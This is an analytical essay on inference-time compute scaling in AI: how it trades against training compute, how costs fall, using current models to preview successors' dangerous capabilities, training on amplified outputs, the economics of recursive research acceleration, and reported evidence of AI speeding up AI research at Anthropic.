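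Each OOM of extra inference compute makes a capability available about a year earlier, and at the average rate of cost decline, the extra cost disappears in about 0.9 years. Most people would therefore get the capability at about the same time as they would have without the extra inference compute, but a few could use it earlier at a high price. This result is rough, because larger training runs and better algorithms drive both the growth in capability and much of the fall in cost.

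Prices can also fall without a task taking less compute. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that reasoning models went from costing 83 times as much per token as other models to costing about half as much within two quarters, as the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 brought competition. Some of the early fall in prices probably came from lower profit margins. Lower margins make a capability affordable to more people, but they don't increase the number of tasks the world's chips can do.

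### Why the first human-level systems may matter less

If the first AI systems to match human workers cost less than those workers, companies could deploy them at a profit and use the money to run more copies. Ord argues that inference scaling weakens this feedback loop. Each tenfold increase in the inference compute a system needs can make it up to ten times as expensive to run, so the first human-level systems may cost more than the people they could replace.

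There would also be fewer copies of the first human-level systems. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a leading model can run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can run only tens of thousands, so the model can do only 1% as many tasks when it is new. Safety researchers could then study human-level systems, and policymakers could see demonstrations of them, before they had transformed the economy.

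The delay formula gives an idea of how long this period might last. If the first systems cost ten times as much as human labour, they would match its price in seven to 11 months, depending on whether the slowing rate or the 13-fold average is used. If they cost 100 times as much, it would take 1.4 to 1.8 years. That is enough time to run many experiments, but not to create most new laws and institutions.

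The argument is weaker for AI research than for the economy as a whole. Tens of thousands of copies couldn't replace many of the world's workers, but Davidson estimates that about that many people work on the software of leading AI systems. AI companies may also be willing to pay far more than a normal wage for research that puts them ahead. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. At that pace, it grows tenfold in a little over three months, much faster than prices fall. The expensive stage may therefore delay most uses of human-level AI but not AI research, the use that would most speed up further progress.

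"Human-level" is also not a single point, as Ord acknowledges. AI is already better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, so a system might be too expensive for one job while already replacing people in another.

### Testing the next model with the current one

If extra inference can make up for less training, a developer might be able to learn what the next model will do before training it. People on online forums have proposed giving the current model, GPT-N, 100 times the normal inference compute and treating the result as a preview of GPT-N+1.

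The main attraction of running GPT-N with more inference compute is safety. A developer usually tests a new model for dangerous abilities soon after training it, when nobody has experience with it and it may not yet have learned to refuse harmful requests. GPT-N has already been through safety testing. The argument is that if GPT-N can't design a biological weapon with 100 times the usual inference compute, GPT-N+1 won't be able to with the normal amount. Developers would also discover new dangerous abilities one at a time as they raised the compute budget, instead of several at once in a new model.

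Running GPT-N with 100 times its normal inference compute may not be enough to match GPT-N+1. The forum argument assumes that GPT-N+1 has 100 times the training compute of GPT-N. By Ord's rule or AlphaCode's exchange rate, 100 times the inference compute makes up for only 20 to 25 times the training compute. GPT-N would need about 700 to 1,000 times its normal inference compute to make up for the full 100-fold difference in training. That may be beyond the point where more inference compute helps, and Ruiloba Portilla found such plateaus among the models released in every half-year studied.

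The preview also can't show abilities that depend on something GPT-N lacks, such as knowledge of a particular fact or any chance of getting a necessary step right. One reply to the forum argument was that GPT-2 could not solve the AIME mathematics exam with any amount of inference compute.

Advances in training can make the preview misleading even from one model to the next. GPT-4o scored 13% on AIME with a majority vote over 64 answers, while o1 scored 74%. A developer who had used the first score to predict the second would have missed what reinforcement learning added. The comparison is slightly unfair because a majority vote is a weak way to use 64 answers.

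More importantly, people will also run GPT-N+1 with extra inference compute. To preview GPT-N+1 with 100 times its normal budget, GPT-N would need roughly 70,000 to 100,000 times its own, which is beyond the range of nearly every technique studied so far. The preview can therefore show what will soon be possible on a normal budget, but it is much less informative about what the next model's most determined users will be able to do.

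Previewing capabilities this way also has practical difficulties. A developer can ask a model to design something dangerous without building it, but someone still has to judge whether the design would work. If the only reliable test is to build it, the preview is either unsafe or inconclusive. The preview also measures only what a model can do, so it may miss changes in what a new model tends to do, such as how often it deceives users.

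A positive result is therefore much more informative than a negative one. If GPT-N can do something dangerous with 100 times the normal amount of compute, a later model will probably do it with a normal amount within a couple of years. But GPT-N+1 might be able to do it even if GPT-N can't.

### How a new method could cause a jump

The argument so far assumes people already know how to use extra inference compute. If they don't, existing models may have a large amount of capability that goes unused until someone finds the right method.

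A larger training run needs chips, electricity and months of computation, and outsiders can often see the data centre being built. A new inference method may need only new software, and some methods need no training, such as the division of labour that improved Qwen 3.7-Plus or the platform that helped Claude finish the Fermat proof.

The size of the jump depends on how far the method extends the useful range of inference. If it lets existing models make good use of two more OOMs of inference compute, the gain equals 1.4 OOMs of pre-training by Ord's rule, or two years of growth at the pace of 2020 to 2024. The improvement could arrive as soon as a developer installed the new software. Forethought notes that o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model at the time, so extensions of several OOMs are possible, although this compares different models.

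A new method could suddenly raise what the best system can do, then spread gradually as the cost falls. If a developer gives 1% of its requests 100 times the normal compute, its total inference compute roughly doubles, but giving every request that much would take 100 times as many chips. The jump would affect many people at once only if the method needed little extra compute or developers had a lot of spare chips. Ord suggests that leading companies may already have 100 times the effective compute of the first data centres that could serve GPT-4 to customers, which would make a quicker spread possible.

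### Using models harder in private

A developer can also use much more inference compute on its own model than its customers do. If OpenAI had set aside 1% of the tokens it was generating in early 2024, it would have matched the output of the whole Fermat project in six days. A developer could take on several such projects without customers noticing worse service.

The o3 preview was a public example of this. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* describes OpenAI as having used close to the maximum inference compute on the benchmark. When OpenAI released o3 to customers in 2025, it confirmed that the model differed from the one tested. Outsiders knew the score only because OpenAI chose to announce it, and for several months they couldn't use the system that had achieved it.

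Secrecy can make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose a developer finds a capability when it is 1,000 times too expensive for customers, and tells nobody until they can afford it. If the price falls 13-fold a year, the developer has 2.7 years of experience with the capability before everyone else sees it arrive suddenly, at a low price. The same can happen if the developer uses its expensive outputs to train the next model instead of selling them. Ord warns that the public and policymakers would then have less time to adjust before a much stronger model appeared.

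Competition limits how long a developer can keep a capability private. A developer that waits 2.7 years to sell a capability will probably lose the market to a rival. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. That comparison uses closed models that outsiders can test, so open-weight models are probably further behind what developers can do in private. Several leading developers could also keep similar capabilities private at the same time, especially if each finds them more valuable for its own research than for sale.

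### Whether reasoning models were a jump

Reasoning models are the best test so far of whether a new way to use inference compute causes a jump in capabilities. On some benchmarks, they clearly caused one. According to ARC Prize, scores on ARC-AGI took four years to rise from 0% to 5%. Interconnects lists 2024 scores of 32% for o1 at its high setting, and 76% and 87% for two tests of o3. ARC Prize called o3 a "genuine breakthrough" and thought that brute force alone couldn't explain its scores. The two o3 tests support this, since using 172 times as many samples added only 12 points, much less than the difference between o1 and o3 with six samples.

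A benchmark can make a moderate improvement look very large. If most of its puzzles are about equally hard, a slight improvement past that difficulty takes a model from solving almost none to almost all. Interconnects also describes the tested o3 as "tuned", so its scores may overstate how well it handled unfamiliar problems in general.

The jump is smaller when measured in training compute. On science and mathematics tests, reasoning produced the same gain as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. That increase took about 17 months when pre-training compute grew fivefold a year. Algorithms were also improving during that time, so the jump was probably worth about a year of progress on tasks that suit long reasoning. It would be smaller on tasks that mostly require knowledge.

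Broader trends show accelerating growth more clearly than they show a sudden jump. METR's first analysis of time horizons, from March 2025, found that the length of task AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Data from the most recent models suggested a doubling time closer to four months. Over a year, the horizon would grow about 3.3-fold at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster one. That difference is large, but it would build up over several model releases.

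The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows a similar pattern. It rose by about eight points a year until the spring of 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. If that date is right, reasoning models can't explain the whole change, because OpenAI didn't release o1 until September 2024. But the date is hard to estimate exactly, and developers may have been using related training methods before o1.

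Data on token use also suggest gradual change. Ruiloba Portilla found that the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew from one half-year to the next, while the gain from each extra token showed no consistent trend. If a new method had suddenly made extra thinking useful on every task, there should have been a clearer break in the data.

Reasoning models therefore appear to have brought about a year's worth of progress at once on mathematics and puzzles, and a lasting increase in the pace of progress more broadly. They needed new training before they could use long chains of thought, which slowed their arrival somewhat. A method that worked on existing models without further training could spread faster.

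### Who gets a capability first

When a capability is new and expensive, the first users are those with the most valuable problems and the most compute. AI developers usually come first because they own or rent the chips and don't pay the markup they charge customers. Governments and large companies come next. OpenAI has already charged ten times its normal price for the version that used the most inference compute. Ord takes this as the end of a period when nearly all users had similar AI.

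Cheaper models eventually bring the capability to everyone else. Epoch AI reported at the end of 2025 that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on benchmarks. This lag applies to models used in the normal way, so someone at home has to wait longer to match a developer's expensive run.

High running costs also make stolen or open-weight models less useful to anyone who wants to deploy them widely, because they still have to pay for inference. But high costs give little protection against someone who needs only a few answers. A criminal group that couldn't afford 100 times the normal compute for a million tasks might easily afford it for ten, and Ord warns that inference scaling could make more models usable for this kind of misuse.

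If a new method causes a sudden jump in capability, its inventor gets the capability first, provided it has enough chips. Rivals catch up when they work out the method or someone publishes it. Reasoning models spread this way quickly, and prices fell within two quarters. If a published method works on models that people have already downloaded, anyone with those models and enough compute can use it immediately. The models' developer can't recall the downloaded copies or add new safeguards to them.

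### Rules based on training compute

Trading training compute for inference compute also weakens laws that use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's AI safety law sets its at 10²⁶. These thresholds worked well when training compute was a good guide to capability. Ord worries that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could use 10,000 times more inference compute and perform like one trained with about 10²⁷, while staying below both thresholds.

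That example only works if training compute can be traded for inference compute over four orders of magnitude of inference, which is more than most techniques allow. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute still did better at every token budget, and concluded that training compute thresholds remain useful. These thresholds can identify many of the models with the highest potential, but they are worse at showing what a smaller model can do for a user with a large budget. Better algorithms also let developers build stronger models below a fixed threshold.

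Regulators could set a lower threshold for models trained to use a lot of inference compute, or test capabilities directly with large inference budgets. Ord points out that the EU's Code of Practice already asks developers to account for inference compute, and that Article 51 of the AI Act lets the EU's AI Office designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. A limit on inference compute would be harder to enforce, since regulators would have to cover how people use a model as well as the model itself. Ord also notes that the EU's threshold requires oversight only when a developer places a model on the EU market, so a developer could run a stronger model privately for months before the requirement applied.

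## Feeding inference back into training and research

A developer can use inference compute to improve later models as well as to answer questions. It can run a model with a lot of inference compute, keep the best outputs and train the next model to produce similar ones with less. It can also use models to research algorithms that reduce the compute needed for later training and inference. Either process can compound, because a better model produces better training data and does better research.

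### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go, is the clearest example of training on outputs that take a lot of inference compute to produce. Like AlphaZero, it combines a neural network, which gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win, with a tree search that calls the network thousands of times. Without search, it plays the move the network rates most probable.

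Ord's essay for Forethought describes the training as a repeated cycle of amplification and distillation. In the amplification step, two copies of the current network play 25,000 games against each other, both using search. In the distillation step, training shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves that search favoured, and its estimates of who will win towards the actual results. The network can then do in one call some of what previously took thousands. With search, the improved network plays better still, so the next 25,000 games provide better training data.

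After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to zero. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds of 25,000 games. The table gives playing strength as Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

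| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| Best human players | low 3,000s |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | 3,055 |

Distillation brought the network alone to about the level of a human professional. Search still added 2,130 Elo points, or odds of about 200,000 to one, so a single call could not fully match thousands of calls. Progress ended when the network could no longer get better at predicting what search would choose.

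In Jones's Hex experiments, search made up for a lack of training. In AlphaGo Zero, the inference compute spent on search in each round also produced the training data for the next network. Go suits this method unusually well because the rules determine the winner, so the verifier is always correct, and the program can generate as many games as it needs.

### Training language models on their own best answers

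For a language model, the amplified version is the same model writing long chains of thought or making many attempts. The developer gives it problems with checkable answers, keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers, and trains the next model on that reasoning.

The next model's gains depend on which parts of the reasoning model's output the developer includes in the training data. If the data contains the full chains of thought, the next model learns to reason at length and still needs a lot of inference compute, as the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 do. If the data contains only the final answers, or reasoning without the detours, the model may learn to reach the answer in far fewer tokens. Ord proposes amplifying GPT-4o into a reasoning model like o1, then training a new model to give o1's answers without the hidden reasoning.

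Soon after OpenAI announced o3, the writer Gwern suggested that the main purpose of a model like o1 was to produce training data for its successors. Every problem that o1 solves is a possible training example for o3, and a developer can cut the dead ends out of a long session to leave a clean solution. On this view, most data-centre computing would go to search, while customers would mostly use the cheaper models trained on the results. Gwern also argued that extra search improves results quickly but soon levels off, so in the long term it is better used to train a model that searches well. Gwern was guessing from outside the company, but the costs make the idea plausible.

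Suppose a developer has the 32-billion-parameter K2 model attempt each of a million problems 100 times, using 10,000 tokens per attempt. That comes to a trillion tokens, or about 6.4 × 10²² FLOP by the 2N rule, which is 1.5% of the compute used to pre-train the model. If the next model can solve such a problem in one attempt instead of 100, it saves nearly a million tokens each time. After about a million uses, the savings equal the compute used to generate the data, leaving aside the compute needed to train on it.

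Outputs made with a lot of inference compute can also relieve a shortage of good text for pre-training. Ord cites court documents showing that Meta's Llama 3 team used LibGen, an illegal library of copyrighted books, because the team could not reach GPT-4's level without it. The public web still had about 30 times as many tokens as a model of that level uses, so quality seems to have been scarcer than quantity. A developer could have a reasoning model write proofs and programs until it finds good ones. For essays, which no program can check, the model could edit each draft several times and keep only the best. It could also read existing human text and discard the weaker part.

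Used once, this method mainly lets developers keep scaling up pre-training. If each new model improves the data for the next round, repeating the method many times might produce much faster progress, as it did in Go.

### Where repeated rounds stall

A weak verifier can stop the process after a single round. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 1% of the time, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. About half the accepted answers are then wrong. If the next model learns to reproduce the accepted answers, its success rate rises from 1% to about 50%, but the other half of its answers are mistakes the verifier can't detect. In the next round the verifier accepts everything, so the training data is no better than the model that wrote it.

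Ord lists other ways the process could fail for language models. It might need a much larger network for each round, take too long per round, need too many rounds, or require years of engineering. Gains could also shrink from one round to the next. If the first round is worth one OOM of training compute and each later round is worth half as much as the one before, the total can never exceed two OOMs. If each round is worth 80% as much as the last, the limit is five OOMs.

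Reinforcement learning already resembles a small version of the loop, since the model learns from its own successful attempts. On OpenAI's chart for o1, each gain of ten percentage points took about four times as much total compute for reinforcement learning. If rounds of equal size followed that trend, a developer that had finished one round would need three more for the next ten points and 12 more for the ten after that. Each round would still improve the model, but by less than the one before, so the process would not run away.

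Wilhelm and Kao tested how best to use compute within one such training run, but not what happens over many generations of models. Training with a 7-billion-parameter model that scored each step of the reasoning led to 71.4% accuracy on two mathematics tests. Training with simple rules led to 69.8% to 70.8% with a similar amount of total compute. With 500 test questions, chance could explain the difference, so the more compute-intensive feedback had no clear advantage where rules could check the answer.

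In the same experiments, the runs that updated the model most usually gave the most correct final answers, but a separate judge of reasoning quality preferred runs with fewer updates. The differences were small, as were the models, but a developer whose verifier checks only final answers may get slightly worse reasoning, which would matter if the next round trains on that reasoning.

The loop may also improve only the abilities that its tasks test. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go and nothing else. Language models transfer more of what they learn to other tasks, but mathematics and programming offer far more reliable feedback than management or political judgement. Repeated rounds would therefore probably widen the gap in ability between these fields.

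### The condition for research to accelerate itself

The other loop improves algorithms instead of training data. To see when it speeds up, suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. An algorithm that makes AI twice as efficient then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But new ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling of efficiency may take more work.

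Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, and twice as many researchers do it. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2.

If r is 1, the two effects cancel and efficiency doubles at a steady pace. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1 and slows if r is less than 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

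| Efficiency doublings per doubling of research (r) | Time for 1st doubling | Time for 5th doubling | Time for 10th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 months | 20 months | 87 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months |
| 2.0 | 6 months | 1.5 months | 8 days |

Nobody knows which row is right. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and their ranges include values above and below 1. They also warn that the available measures of research effort and its results are poor.

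In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the same quantity, r, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, which gives an r of 1. Other estimates they cite have efficiency growing 3.5-fold or tenfold a year, which would raise r to 1.1 or 2.1 if research effort still tripled. The middle estimates are therefore close to the threshold, and reasonable changes to one input imply very different futures.

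With a fixed number of human researchers, software progress does not accelerate on its own. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of historical data by Erdil and others, and by Eth and Davidson for Forethought, that reach this conclusion. Any acceleration therefore has to come from AI adding to the research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues also work out what the acceleration would need to sustain itself without growth in staff or chips while AI systems don't yet do all the research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which one more point takes about 15% more effective compute. If algorithmic progress is proportional to research effort, a model that scores one point higher has to make research at least 15% more productive.

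Whether that happens depends partly on the exchange rate between training and inference compute. From Villalobos and Atkinson's exchange rates, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one ECI point is worth as much to AI workers as 16% to 35% more inference compute. The research budget also pays for people and experiments, so in their model the effect on total research effort is proportional to AI workers' share of spending. By that formula, AI workers would need about half the budget to reach the threshold at the 35% rate, and even the whole budget would fall just short at 16%.

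The companies haven't published that share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, though probably from a very low level. The formula also doesn't account for reductions in the compute each AI worker needs, which would lower the required share.

A better model can also take over research tasks that only people could do before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates this effect from the saving in compute. In the paper's model, research tasks depend on one another, so reducing the compute AI needs for tasks it already does helps less and less while people remain the bottleneck on the rest.

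AI may speed up only some kinds of algorithmic work, which would produce a spurt instead of lasting acceleration. Suppose training has two stages that each take half the compute. If AI makes one stage ten times as efficient, the total falls by only 45%. Even if that stage needed no compute, training would still take half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing software run faster. Some of these improvements have low limits, because code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

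### Thinking and experiments use the same chips

Automated researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised this in a discussion of the *AI 2027* scenario, which at one point has 330,000 automated researchers thinking at 57 times human speed. Once AI does the thinking that people do today, it uses the same chips as the experiments, so running more automated researchers leaves less compute for their tests. One of the scenario's forecasters replied that the scenario already sets some compute aside for experiments.

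The best way to divide compute between thinking and experiments depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose that research effort equals the square root of the product of thinking compute and experiment compute. A company that uses 10% of its chips for thinking and the rest for experiments could raise its research effort by two-thirds by increasing the thinking share to 50%. If it then increased that share to 90%, research effort would fall by 40%, because its many researchers would have little compute left for experiments.

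Economists describe this relationship with the elasticity of substitution. When it is zero, thinking and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments. When it is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments almost without limit. The table shows how much research effort grows when thinking increases and experiments don't, assuming that both are equally important at the start.

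| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no increase | no increase |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies respond by using much more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes.

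Whitfill and Wu's simplest model gives an elasticity of 2.58. But as leading models grow, a realistic test of an idea may need more compute too, so another of their models counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of a leading model. It gives an elasticity of about zero. With an elasticity of 2.58, AI research could accelerate explosively on fixed hardware if r is above 1. With an elasticity near zero, it could do so only if ideas got easier to find so quickly that human researchers alone would have caused an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

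The data are too limited to show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess several of the inputs. They assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. A different constant ratio wouldn't matter, but if the ratio changed a lot, the estimate of zero could be badly wrong. On the other hand, if the simple model were correct, adding the size of training runs to it should not have changed its result, but it changed the result completely.

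Past inventions suggest that experiments don't always have to be large. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 pre-training improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have made about half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. The experiments in the paper introducing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the K2 model's pre-training compute.

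These figures count only published experiments, not failed ones or later full-scale tests. Among inventions that needed significant compute, the amount also grew about 2.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones, so researchers who test only small models may miss some improvements. An elasticity of zero still seems too pessimistic, because a researcher who thinks harder can design a smaller test or drop a bad idea before testing it. The more important uncertainty is how much compute this extra thinking can replace.

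### What faster thinking changes

Serial speed shortens the time researchers spend on designing experiments, writing code and interpreting results. An AI that thinks at 57 times human speed can do almost five years of thinking in a month, but the chips still run only a month's worth of experiments in that time.

The AI can work on other ideas while it waits for results, but testing those ideas also takes chips. Fast thinking is therefore most useful in research that needs only short experiments or none, such as work on the mathematics of training. It helps least with questions that require a full training run.

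Speed also affects how quickly a model can learn from its own reasoning. At 100 tokens a second, a 100,000-token attempt takes about 17 minutes. If a training run needs 1,000 updates and each must wait for new attempts, the total wait is nearly 12 days. At 750 tokens a second, the wait falls to a day and a half. For tasks that take an agent 24 hours, 1,000 updates would take almost three years. Developers can reduce the waiting by starting new attempts before the old ones finish, but the model then learns partly from attempts by its earlier versions.

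### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The companies' own figures suggest a large effect. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). But more code doesn't mean proportionally more progress, because AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before.

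Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models in 2025. On benchmarks of AI research, leading models generally beat people given eight to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they still do badly on complex debugging.

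Anthropic staff surveyed about Mythos Preview estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR put the effect of AI on their own work at 1.4 to 2 times. Such estimates are unreliable. A study of experienced programmers found that AI tools from early 2025 made them less productive.

The best independent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had extensive access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further increases. But Anthropic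 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR separated the effect of AI from that of more chips or staff. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress, plausibly caused by AI, at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research. The company wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

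A doubling of the pace is not enough to show that the acceleration compounds. Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 ECI points higher. Even if AI had made research four times as productive between those two models, the average gain would be 9% per point. An average of 15% would require AI to have made research more than nine times as productive.

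METR's result allows a similar calculation. If algorithms and compute normally contribute equally to progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress without faster growth in compute. If AI tripled research effort over 16 points, the average gain would be about 7% per point. But if nearly all of that increase came with the last seven points, it would be about 17% per point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so an average over almost two years may understate what the newest models add.

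Companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research budgets among AI workers, experiments and people. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a first snapshot of how much research AI performs and how the company allocates its compute.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use pre-training loss to agree on limits on the pace of development. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures but points out that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss alone would therefore miss improvements from training a finished base model on its own successful attempts.
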